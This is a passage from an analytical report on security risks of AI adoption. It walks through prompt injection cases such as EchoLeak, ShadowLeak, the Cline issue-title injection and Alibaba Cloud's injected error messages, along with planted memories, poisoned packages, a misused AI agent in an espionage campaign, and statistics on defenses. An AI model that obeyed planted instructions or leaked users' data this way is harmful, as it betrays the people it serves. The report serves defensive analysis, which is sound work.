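Microsoft's incident responders illustrated the problem with a scenario published in March (Microsoft, 2026). A finance analyst receives a link to an article on a trusted news site. An attacker has added an instruction to the end of the web address, after a # sign. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, so the news site can't detect or remove it. When the analyst clicks "Summarize this article", the AI tool includes the whole address in the text it gives the model. The model follows the instruction and describes the article as highly negative.

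The analyst did nothing unsafe, and both the article and the website are genuine. The tool doesn't steal data or run code, so the harm is limited to whatever the analyst decides after reading the summary. The scenario is fictional, but it builds on HashJack, an attack researchers had already demonstrated. A developer could stop this version by removing everything after the # sign in the address before the model sees it. But the analyst's employer hadn't approved the tool and may not have known anyone was using it.

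### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attack can do much more harm when the assistant also has access to private data and a way to send it out. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a vulnerability, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. A single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential information.

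The email contained instructions worded like an ordinary business request. Nothing happened until the employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal documents it needed for its answer. The planted instructions made Copilot add an image to the answer whose web address contained confidential information. When the employee's application automatically tried to load the image, it sent that information to the researchers' server.

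Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps. A classifier, software trained to recognize certain kinds of text, screened for prompt injection, but the wording of the email got past it. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The application loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere. The researchers needed all three gaps, so closing any one would have stopped the automatic theft.

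Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. The employee does have to use Copilot, but only for ordinary work, so security training would have made little difference.

Aim Security reported the problem to Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the American government's vulnerability database rated it at 7.5. These scores measure how serious an attack could be. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is correct in that it worked on a product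 companies were using, but the only known thefts took place in Aim Security's own tests.

### Other demonstrations, and attacks on real users

Researchers have taken over many other assistants in tests. The ShadowLeak attack used an email with hidden instructions to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Deep Research runs on the provider's servers, so the stolen data never passed through the user's browser, and an employer monitoring the user's computer might not have noticed the theft.

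Another demonstration shows that approving a tool once may not be enough. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a harmless-looking tool, built by Invariant Labs, that offered an AI agent a random fact each day. The company later changed the tool's description, which the agent reads to learn how the tool works. The new description made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to another phone number through a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved.

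Some attacks exploit an assistant's permissions without planting any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Manifold Security had found a way for other browser extensions to control Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The assistant had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real. A malicious extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The victim would already need to have a malicious extension installed, which is plausible given how many people installed the fake AI extensions in the Chrome Web Store.

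These tests show what an attacker could do, but the researchers chose the target and its settings and could keep trying until something worked. Attacks that harmed real users are harder to find. One of the clearest cases involved Cline, an AI coding tool, in February 2026.

Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort issues, the problem reports that people posted on GitHub. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could start the bot by opening an issue, and the bot could run commands and change files. To sort the reports, it probably only needed to read and label them. Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an attacker could take control of the bot by putting an instruction in an issue's title. He reported this to Cline, got no response and published the finding on 9 February.

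Eight days later, somebody used a stolen publishing key to release a modified version of Cline. Without asking the user, it installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. The release was available for about eight hours. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced the attack to a GitHub issue with an injected instruction in its title. The attacker may have learned the technique from Khan's post.

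*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected people is probably lower, since some may have downloaded the package twice and automated systems also download packages. The attack could have been much worse if the attacker had chosen an infostealer instead of OpenClaw, which is a legitimate program.

Criminals are also leaving instructions on websites for any AI agent that visits. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found live sites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. These sites are evidence of attempts, but they don't show that any agent paid.

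Planted instructions can also come from a company the user has good reason to trust. In December, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, had used its error messages to instruct AI agents to provide the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions, among other things. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. The developer who noticed the messages didn't supply any of the information, and there is no sign that any agent did.

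The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. Like the signature on a program, the certificate was evidence of where the message came from, but it didn't make the instructions safe to follow. So a company can't solve the problem just by limiting its agents to reputable sources.

### Planted memories

Prompt injection usually affects one task. An attacker can prolong the effect by getting the assistant to store the injected instruction in its memory, where many assistants keep facts and preferences from earlier conversations. The assistant may then treat the instruction as the user's own preference, as it does in Microsoft's story about the chief financial officer. The attack can continue without the user revisiting the original page. This resembles malware persistence, except that the assistant stores a sentence and no malicious program is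 running.

The "Summarize with AI" button in that story works because many assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a request already typed in. A careful user could see the extra instruction by hovering over the button and reading the address.

Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links from 60 days of email traffic. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. They could use free tools to create the buttons, which the tools' makers advertise as a way to get AI assistants to mention a website more often. Microsoft didn't count how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. The effect depended on the assistant and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported in Copilot.

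These findings show companies using the method for advertising, not a criminal campaign. A criminal could use the same method to make an assistant recommend a fraudulent investment site, for example. Microsoft suggests that users check what their assistants have stored and delete anything they don't recognize. This should work for an obvious advertisement, but a user might not notice a planted memory that looks like an ordinary preference.

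### Poisoned packages and plugins

Developers build most AI applications partly from packages of ready-made software that they download from public collections. An attacker who can publish a harmful version of a popular package may reach everyone who installs or updates it. Supply chain attacks like this are much older than AI assistants, but AI projects have given attackers new packages to target.

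LiteLLM lets an application use many AI models through a single connection. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two harmful versions of it on PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the Python programming language. The versions searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials needed to publish LiteLLM. They then uploaded the harmful versions directly to PyPI. The code in LiteLLM's GitHub repository did not contain the harmful changes, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

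LiteLLM said the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but advised anyone who had installed the package during a period of more than five hours to check whether they were affected. Some victims may not have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other software, including tools for building AI agents, can install it automatically. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were safe because it used fixed, older versions of its packages.

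Sophos found a harmful LiteLLM package on a customer's computer during its review of a year's AI-related cases. Another case involved claude-mem, a plugin that Socket says carries information from one Claude session to the next. The copy Sophos investigated downloaded and ran code from a GitHub repository. Sophos called the package malicious but didn't say whether someone had tampered with the real plugin or made an imitation.

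Sophos could confirm that both packages ran but not whether a person or an AI agent had installed them. Records from the computer may not show which, because an agent often works through its user's account. A person might notice a strange name, read the release notes or wait a few days before updating. An agent that installs packages on its own may run a harmful version within minutes of its publication. Training employees would help if a person installed the packages, but if an agent did, the companies should limit what agents can install.

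These were only two of the 38 cases in Sophos's review, while 30 involved imitations of AI software. Neither proves that an agent has installed malware on its own, though both are consistent with that.

Some malicious packages rely partly on the victim using an AI tool. OSV's *Malicious code in supabase-javascript (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes three packages that added a settings file for Claude Code. The file made the malware run every time Claude Code opened the project, and an investigator who checks only scheduled tasks might miss it. The malware also ran when someone first installed the package, so a developer without Claude Code could still have lost passwords.

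### SesameOp and trusted AI traffic

Attackers can also misuse an AI service without manipulating a model. In July 2025, DART was investigating a break-in at an organization where the attackers had been present for several months. It found a backdoor that received commands through an OpenAI service. Microsoft (2025) named the backdoor SesameOp and concluded that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage.

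The SesameOp backdoor used the Assistants API, a service that let developers build their own AI assistants and store messages for them on OpenAI's servers. The backdoor regularly checked the list of assistants in the attackers' OpenAI account for a short label indicating whether to wait or collect a command. If there was a command, it downloaded the message, decrypted it and ran the command on the victim's computer. It then encrypted the result and posted it to the same account for the attackers to read.

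The attackers used OpenAI's servers to relay commands, but no AI model wrote or carried them out. The service worked as OpenAI had designed it. OpenAI disabled the account after DART reported it, and had already planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026. The attackers could still adapt the method to another service. Sophos, for example, found malware that took its commands from a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service.

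SesameOp's traffic is hard to distinguish from that of legitimate applications built on OpenAI's service because both go to the same address. Encryption hides the contents of both, and SesameOp also encrypted its messages separately. If a security team sees JustAskJacky contacting a random-looking domain, it can investigate or block the domain, but blocking the OpenAI address would also stop the company's genuine AI applications from working.

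The program that makes the connection is a better clue. Microsoft published a search that lists which programs on a company's computers contact OpenAI, and how often. An analyst would expect to see an approved chatbot on the list, but an accounting program might need an explanation. However, SesameOp loaded itself into a legitimate program, so the analyst might see a familiar name. The search also becomes less useful as more programs add AI features. In a company that doesn't use OpenAI, even one connection would be suspicious.

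### Which attacks depend on adopting AI

SesameOp would work at an organization that doesn't use AI, although at one that does, the organization's own AI traffic could help hide it. Other attacks work only if somebody is using an AI system.

| Attack | Possible only because of AI adoption? |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes, because an AI system has to read the text |
| Planted memories | Yes, because an assistant has to store the instruction |
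| Malware that starts with an AI coding tool | Yes for that way of starting, but it may also run without the tool |
| Harmful package that an agent installs by itself | Yes for the agent's role, but a person could install the same package |
| Harmful version of LiteLLM | Partly, because few companies need LiteLLM without AI, but attackers can poison any package |
| SesameOp | No |

Victims may not have chosen to adopt the AI that attackers misuse. Employees may use an assistant that their employer hasn't approved, as in Microsoft's scenario. In the Cline case, the AI bot belonged to the supplier, and the people who received unwanted software had no control over the bot's permissions. A company that bans AI agents could still be affected if one of its software suppliers uses them.

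### Defenses against prompt injection in 2026

A few days after reporting Asaolu's talk, Infosecurity Magazine covered another talk from the same conference. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". The best models have since become much harder to manipulate, but developers still can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

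Anthropic's results from February show how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on a model operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 57.1% even with safeguards.

In July, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against its new model, Claude Opus 5, in 129 tests of browser agents. The Decoder also reported that in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. These tests differ too much from February's for a direct comparison, and 15 attempts are far fewer than 200. Still, Asaolu's word "easily" seems to fit the February results better than the July ones. Many companies will also be using models that are older or cheaper than the best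 available.

Other results suggest that the problem goes beyond one developer. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Sol model that score for resisting instructions in outside content. If this is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office work such as analyzing a bond portfolio, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider tested. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the result is consistent with the developers' own figures.

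A low failure rate may not be enough, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison similarly considers 95% a failing grade for security products that claim to catch that share of attacks.

Training a model on more examples of attacks doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which such training left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same trick thousands of times, so a developer can overestimate how much the model has learned.

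Microsoft therefore combines several defenses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, and Prompt Shields, which is designed to detect attacks. Both can fail against a cleverly worded instruction, as Microsoft's classifier did with EchoLeak. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to decide what an agent may do with it. These rules can block an action even if an attack has fooled the model.

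However, fixed rules make an assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping email from outsiders separate from a company's internal documents, but acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. For example, a sales manager who asks whether a customer's complaint is justified needs the assistant to read both the complaint and the customer's records. The company could still allow this if the manager had to send the reply and the assistant had no other way to send data out.

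## How common these attacks are, and how new

Almost every route described so far has worked against either a real victim or a researcher's test system. It is much harder to find out how often criminals use each one. Most published figures are counts of emails sent, advertisements seen or files downloaded, and few show how many organizations were harmed.

### Sophos's 38 cases

The closest thing to a count of AI-related attacks on organizations is Sophos's review of cases from 2 July 2025 to 29 June 2026. The cases came from its Managed Detection and Response service, whose analysts monitor customers' computers and deal with intruders. The analysts had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, but Sophos confirmed only 34 of them (40%) as real attacks in which AI played a part. Another 27 merely contained a word related to AI. The remaining 25 were false alarms, in which a developer's legitimate AI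 tool had behaved enough like malware to trigger a detection.

Sophos added four cases from other investigations, for a total of 38, and sorted them all by the role AI played. It separated attacks that target AI, by abusing AI products, brands or suppliers, from attacks in which criminals use AI.

| Type of case | Cases | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting AI | 35 | 92% |
| Imitating AI software (included in the 35) | 30 | 79% |
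| Attackers using AI | 3 | 8% |

Attackers used the Claude name in 26 cases, or 68%. Five cases targeted AI without imitating software. Two of these involved the poisoned LiteLLM and claude-mem packages, and the other three were probably AI-themed lures with no fake program, such as a supposed Microsoft Copilot document that led to a phishing page.

These are shares of AI-related cases only. Sophos didn't say how many cases it handled in total that year. AI-related attacks would be 3.8% of 1,000 cases, but less than 0.1% of 50,000. So although 79% of the AI-related attacks involved fake AI software, such software wasn't necessarily common across all of Sophos's cases.

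The split between 35 and three also depends on how Sophos found the cases. All three attacks in which criminals used AI were among the four added later, so none of them had been tagged. An installer called "Claude Setup" is easy to tag, but malware written with an AI model's help may contain no sign of it. Sophos could be sure about the trojan controlled through Slack only because it found the developer's code repository, where an account named "claude" had contributed changes. The tag may also have missed programs like JustAskJacky, because an analyst who found its backdoor under the title ManualReaderPro would have had little reason to connect it with AI.

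### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* gives far larger numbers for the same 12 months. On an average day, the company screens 5.2 billion emails, blocks about 4.7 million new malicious files and analyzes 31 million warnings about user accounts. These numbers mainly measure how much Microsoft can see, not how many break-ins occur, because most emails are harmless and a blocked file is an attack that failed.

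*Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that attackers got in through phishing in 23% of incidents, up from 7% a year earlier, and through public-facing applications in 24%, up from 15%. Social engineering, which must exclude phishing here, fell from 15% to 7%.

Some of the rise in phishing could come from how Microsoft sorts its cases. Phishing and other social engineering together rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller change than for phishing alone. Coker mentions no category for fake AI software.

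The *Digital Defense Report* also warns that attackers already target AI. In a summary for security executives, Microsoft (2026) says that four techniques made up about 90% of the attack activity it saw against AI systems on Azure, its cloud service: malicious link injection (52%), jailbreaks (16%), abuse of tools and agents (12%) and abuse of identities and credentials (10%). Like Sophos, Microsoft gives percentages without the total. The percentages also measure activity, not damage, and some of the jailbreaks may have been customers testing what a chatbot would say.

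An analysis from May 2026 found that AI browsers were the entry point for incidents involving 57 malware families. That figure counts types of malware, so the number of victims could be a few dozen or many thousands. More than 40% of the organizations in Microsoft's data use AI browsers daily, and some ordinary infections will begin in any browser that people use all day.

### Other counts of break-ins

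The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecommunications company, covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorized person. The records come from almost 100 contributors, including law enforcement agencies, insurance brokers and forensics firms. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analyzed 4,875 incidents from an earlier period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*.

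| Dataset | Period | Phishing | Exploited software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | 23% | 24% |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | 16% | 31% |
| ENISA | July 2024 to June 2025 | 60% | 21% |

The categories don't match exactly, because Microsoft's figure for software flaws covers only public-facing applications. The large gap between the phishing figures suggests that these organizations see different victims or define phishing differently.

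These breakdowns have no separate category for fake AI software. The closest is ENISA's "malicious applications", which accounted for 8% of intrusions. Fake AI assistants would be only part of that 8%, since it includes every other harmful program too, though ENISA may have counted some fake assistants as phishing instead.

CERT-EU responds to attacks on the EU's own institutions and has no security products to sell. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* describes nine significant incidents that year, seven of which began with a software vulnerability. Nine cases are too few for an estimate, but they are consistent with the larger datasets, in which attackers often get in without anyone installing a program.

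Fake AI software therefore probably starts only a small share of serious break-ins, even though many organizations encounter it (Red Canary found the JustAskJacky family at 7.4% of its customers). But these datasets could miss many cases. Verizon would not count a laptop with a dormant backdoor as a breach, because nobody has confirmed that data left it. Verizon also gathered records in bulk from major public extortion and espionage campaigns, which may give highly visible attacks more weight than stealthy ones. Its data end in October 2025, the month JustAskJacky peaked and several months before InstallFix and the fake DeepSeek repository appeared.

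### Attackers who use AI themselves

Criminals can use malware written with a chatbot against a company that has banned AI. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes attackers using AI to invent personas, forge documents and refine deepfakes, none of which requires the victim to use AI. These attacks are a serious problem, but a company can't judge from them whether its own adoption of AI is dangerous.

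Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify.

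Verizon worked with Anthropic on 793 such accounts and found that most of the attackers wanted help with well-known methods. In the median case, 55 known malicious or hacking programs already used the technique, and fewer than 2.5% of cases involved a rare technique. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in. Yet Verizon found that phishing's share of breaches had barely changed in several years, so AI may be helping criminals write emails without making them much more successful. Coker attributes part of the increase in Microsoft's phishing figures to AI. Microsoft's data are more recent, so Verizon and Coker could both be right.

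AI agents that carry out much of an attack themselves do seem new. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude Code scanned networks, collected credentials and used them to reach other systems without waiting for instructions, although a human directed the final download of data. Guru and colleagues found that the attackers used no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts did. Microsoft dates the first autonomous attacks of this sort to July 2026 and says that volumes remain low.

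Sophos had not confirmed any of these attacks when its review ended in June. One of its three cases involved ransomware that an AI model may have written. The ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand.

Microsoft's Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, concluded that criminals' use of AI creates no new class of attack and only makes existing ones easier to find and carry out. This conclusion does not cover fake AI tools or prompt injection.

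### What each company can see

Security researchers tend to find the AI attacks closest to their employers' products. Sophos monitors customers' computers and mostly found fake installers. Microsoft's Azure figures come from AI systems running in its cloud, where malicious links were the main problem. Anthropic examined Claude accounts and found people writing malware. All these findings can be correct, but none of the companies can tell from its own data which problem is largest.

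Sophos's customers are not a random sample, because they pay for monitoring, and even they may leave some machines out. In the Slack-controlled trojan case, the attackers broke into a device that the customer had not enrolled in the service. Sophos began responding when they moved on to monitored computers, and it might never have counted the case if they had stayed on the first device.

Security companies also sell remedies for the problems they describe. They can benefit from calling a threat new, which helps to sell new products, or familiar, which suggests that customers were right to buy the existing ones. Microsoft benefits from both arguments. Its *Digital Defense Report* urges organizations to defend themselves with AI, and most of its September post about familiar tactics promotes Microsoft Defender, its security software. Sophos sells the kind of existing controls that it says can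 deal with fake AI tools, but it explains many of its cases in enough detail for others to judge whether that claim is reasonable.

### The case for new openings

Bradshaw's argument holds if adopting AI exposes more people to the malware, even if the malware isn't new. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as use of unapproved "shadow AI", but the full report also counts authorized tools. Many of these people are choosing and installing unfamiliar software. An accountant knows what an ordinary invoice looks like but may not know what a normal Claude Code installation looks like. Each product launch also gives criminals another chance to publish a fake before users know where to find the real product.

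Adopting AI can also make attacks harder to notice. The 25 false alarms in Sophos's review all came from legitimate AI tools for developers. A security team that has dismissed several of these alarms could easily dismiss one caused by a real attack, and this problem grows with every legitimate tool the company installs.

An AI system can also give an attacker a tool or access that was not there before. Malware called s1ngularity hijacked AI command-line tools that its victims had installed and used them to search for secrets. Microsoft says the malware leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files across 225 victims. On a computer without such a tool, it would have needed another way to search. An attacker who takes over a company's AI agent gains whatever access the company gave the agent.

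### The case for old tricks

Microsoft argued the opposite in September, writing, "What has changed is the wrapper." It concluded that companies should not treat every new lure as a new category of risk. Sophos's evidence is stronger because it comes from actual cases. Where attackers had imitated AI software, the decisive protections relied on conventional signs of how malware arrives and behaves, so the AI branding made no difference to them.

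If AI had never become popular, the same criminals would probably have used other bait. JustAskJacky's operators offered product manuals and sudoku alongside their AI helpers. AI adoption may change which lures people fall for without increasing the number of victims. Verizon's data are consistent with this. The share of breaches involving human mistakes or manipulation rose from 60% to 62% in a year, while regular AI use tripled. But that measure is so broad that AI lures could have added many victims without visibly changing it.

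Coker quotes Microsoft as saying of weaknesses in accounts and permissions that "most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI". The usual failure is that companies give accounts too much permanent access, and they can create the same danger by giving too much to a powerful AI agent.

### How each route compares

The two arguments are partly about different questions. Attackers can find new victims with an old method, so what Microsoft's speakers said in June did not contradict the company's September post. The table separates what AI adoption adds to each attack from what was already familiar.

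| Route | What AI adoption adds | What is familiar |
|---|---|---|
| JustAskJacky | A believable reason to install an unknown program | A trojan, which works equally well as a sudoku game |
| Fake downloads of AI brands | Many first-time users and frequent launches | Imitation websites, advertisements and manipulated search results |
| InstallFix | Users with no programming experience who paste commands | Tricking people into running a command |
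| AI browser extensions | Private chatbot conversations to steal | Extensions that spy on browsing |
| Phishing in an AI company's name | Another trusted brand | Fake account warnings |
| Fraudulent code signing | Nothing | Stolen keys and false identities |
| Flaws in AI-written code | More code, sometimes with less review | The flaws themselves, which people also write |
| Prompt injection and planted memories | A system that may obey text from strangers | The aim of deceiving someone who has access |
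| Poisoned AI packages | New packages to attack, and agents that may install them unsupervised | Supply chain attacks |
| SesameOp | Legitimate AI traffic to hide in | A backdoor that takes orders through a trusted service |

The argument that these attacks are old tricks is more convincing for fake software and phishing. AI is a good pretext for these attacks, but criminals could use another, and defenders already know how to look for what happens next. The strongest objection is InstallFix, because some of its victims would probably never have opened a terminal without AI coding tools.

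Flawed code gives attackers a new opening mainly at businesses that could not write software before and now publish applications nobody has checked.

Prompt injection is the clearest new opportunity for attackers, since it works only where somebody uses an AI system. It resembles social engineering in some ways, but an employee who receives a strange request can ask a colleague about it. An employee would also become suspicious after receiving 200 versions of the same request, while an AI assistant may read each one without remembering the others.

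Fake AI software has many more documented victims than prompt injection, perhaps partly because it is easier to detect. A fake installer leaves files and often a scheduled task on the victim's computer, while an assistant that leaks a document through a web address, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak tests, leaves no malware for a company like Sophos to find.

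## What organizations can do, and how well it works

Most of the advice Asaolu and Bradshaw gave in London was about managing software and people. Bradshaw advised removing unneeded applications, which she called one of the most common recommendations "we give customers". Asaolu told organizations to "provide a clear roadmap for safe adoption", discuss AI at board level, carry out security reviews and monitor for unusual behavior. Palmer added that everyone from the board to junior staff should know the risks of downloading unauthorized AI tools. He mentioned no Microsoft product in his account of the advice.

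Each measure works against some of the attacks and not others.

| Measure | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove programs with no business need | JustAskJacky and other backdoors that stay on a computer | Infostealers that finish before anyone checks |
| Offer approved AI tools | Fake downloads and InstallFix, if the employer installs the real tool | Prompt injection against the approved tool |
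| Review AI systems for security | Flaws in AI-written code, and agents with too much access | Fake tools that employees install themselves |
| Monitor for unusual behavior | Backdoors and poisoned packages, and perhaps SesameOp | A planted memory that biases an assistant's advice |
| Inform employees | Fake downloads and phishing | EchoLeak, or a package that an agent installs by itself |

A security team may need the board's support to remove a program that a senior manager likes, although involving the board doesn't directly block attacks. Senior managers may be the ones who need persuading. In a survey published by BlackFog (2026), which sells software to prevent data theft, 69% of presidents and top executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

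### How many employees use unapproved AI

Bradshaw's advice to know what employees are using is hard to follow because many use shadow AI, meaning tools their employer hasn't approved or doesn't know about. According to Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a February 2026 report on AI security, 29% of employees have used unapproved AI agents. BlackFog's survey gives a higher figure for AI tools in general. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* covers a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers one by Resume Now, a careers website.

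| Survey | Respondents | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,725 data security leaders in several countries, July to August 2025 | Employees' use of unapproved AI agents | 29% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff, November 2025 | Use of AI tools the employer hadn't approved | 49% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organizations in 12 countries, December 2025 to January 2026 | Use of AI outside the IT department's control | Between one fifth and one third |
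| Resume Now | 1,020 employees, May 2026 | Use of personally sourced AI tools for work | 76% |

Microsoft paid a research firm, Hypothesis Group, to carry out its survey, and BlackFog paid Sapio Research. Microsoft and BlackFog both sell products that address the problem their surveys measured. Lenovo and Resume Now published their own surveys.

Microsoft's figure is the hardest to interpret, because the respondents were security leaders, not the employees whose behavior it describes. *Cyber Pulse* doesn't give the wording of the question. The 29% might be the leaders' average estimate of how many of their employees use unapproved agents, or the share of leaders who said it happened at their organization. Other results from the same survey are shares of leaders. For example, *Security Leaders Ramp Up Agentic Use Cases* (Smith, 2026) reports that 58% of the leaders said employees used personal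 logins to access AI for work.

The other surveys differ partly because they count different things. Resume Now's 76% includes anyone who found their own AI tool. In the same survey, 41% of workers said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, so some of the people who found their own tool may not have broken any rule. People may also hide unapproved use when their employer could see their answers, though these were outside surveys.

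Technical monitoring doesn't rely on employees to report their AI use honestly. Verizon's 2026 breach report found that 67% of people who used AI services on work devices used accounts their employer didn't manage, according to Security Point Break (2026).

None of these figures shows how many employees install unfamiliar programs. Somebody who opens ChatGPT in a browser with a personal account is using shadow AI and may leak a confidential document, but can't get JustAskJacky that way. The closest figure is Verizon's finding that more than 15% of users at the average company had an unauthorized AI browser extension.

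### Banning AI tools or supplying approved ones

A ban on AI websites wouldn't keep JustAskJacky out, because the program has its own websites and an employee may have downloaded it to read manuals. Supplying an approved assistant can help by removing the employee's reason to search for one, but only if the company also installs it or provides the correct link. An employee who hears that Claude Code is allowed and searches for the installation page will see the same malicious advertisements as everyone else.

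The evidence on whether either policy reduces shadow AI is weak. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organizations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. Only one reported no shadow AI, which it credited to an early, comprehensive block on unapproved tools. Managers at the other 26 described shadow AI as common.

That one organization may have succeeded, or its managers may have been unable to see what employees did on their phones. Several managers at other organizations warned that strict blocking pushes people onto personal devices, and one pointed out that employees can photograph their screens.

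Most of the organizations preferred to supply an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Managers thought this reduced the risk, and one thought employees would find their own tools if they weren't given any. But employees with an approved tool went on using others, particularly when they found the approved one lacking. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it was acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if the company offered no approved option. That attitude is a reason to offer one, but the figure doesn't show what people do once they have it.

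TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* reports that 79% of organizations supply AI services, yet 53% of knowledge workers admitted using unapproved ones. So approved tools don't end shadow AI, and these figures can't show whether such tools reduce it.

Netskope, which sells tools for monitoring and blocking cloud services, reports that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% over a year, while the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. But the number of AI users tripled. At an organization that went from 100 AI users to 300, the number using personal accounts would have risen from 78 to 141.

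Netskope found a similar pattern in Europe. According to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*, the share of people using AI applications rose from 35% to 65%, while the share of those users on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%. Multiplying the two shares gives about 28% of people using AI through personal accounts in both years. Managed accounts therefore appear to have accounted for the growth in AI use without reducing personal use. Personal use might have grown much more without them, but Netskope had no comparison group to test this.

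Netskope also says that blocking has been very effective. The number of AI applications it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, while the number in use at the average organization rose only from six to eight. Blocking may not be the reason for the small rise, since employees might not have wanted most of the new applications anyway.

No published study seems to have compared similar organizations with and without a ban, or followed the same employees before and after they got an approved tool. A large company could run such a study fairly easily by introducing the tool in some departments first and counting unapproved installations in all of them. Until one does, the most sensible policy seems to be supplying an approved tool before blocking the alternatives, because employees lose less when the block starts. Some of the Australian organizations did this.

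Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 68% of organizations in IBM's 2026 study had no governance for managing AI or detecting shadow AI. Only 38% required the IT department's approval before deploying AI, down from 45% a year earlier.

### Controlling what employees can run

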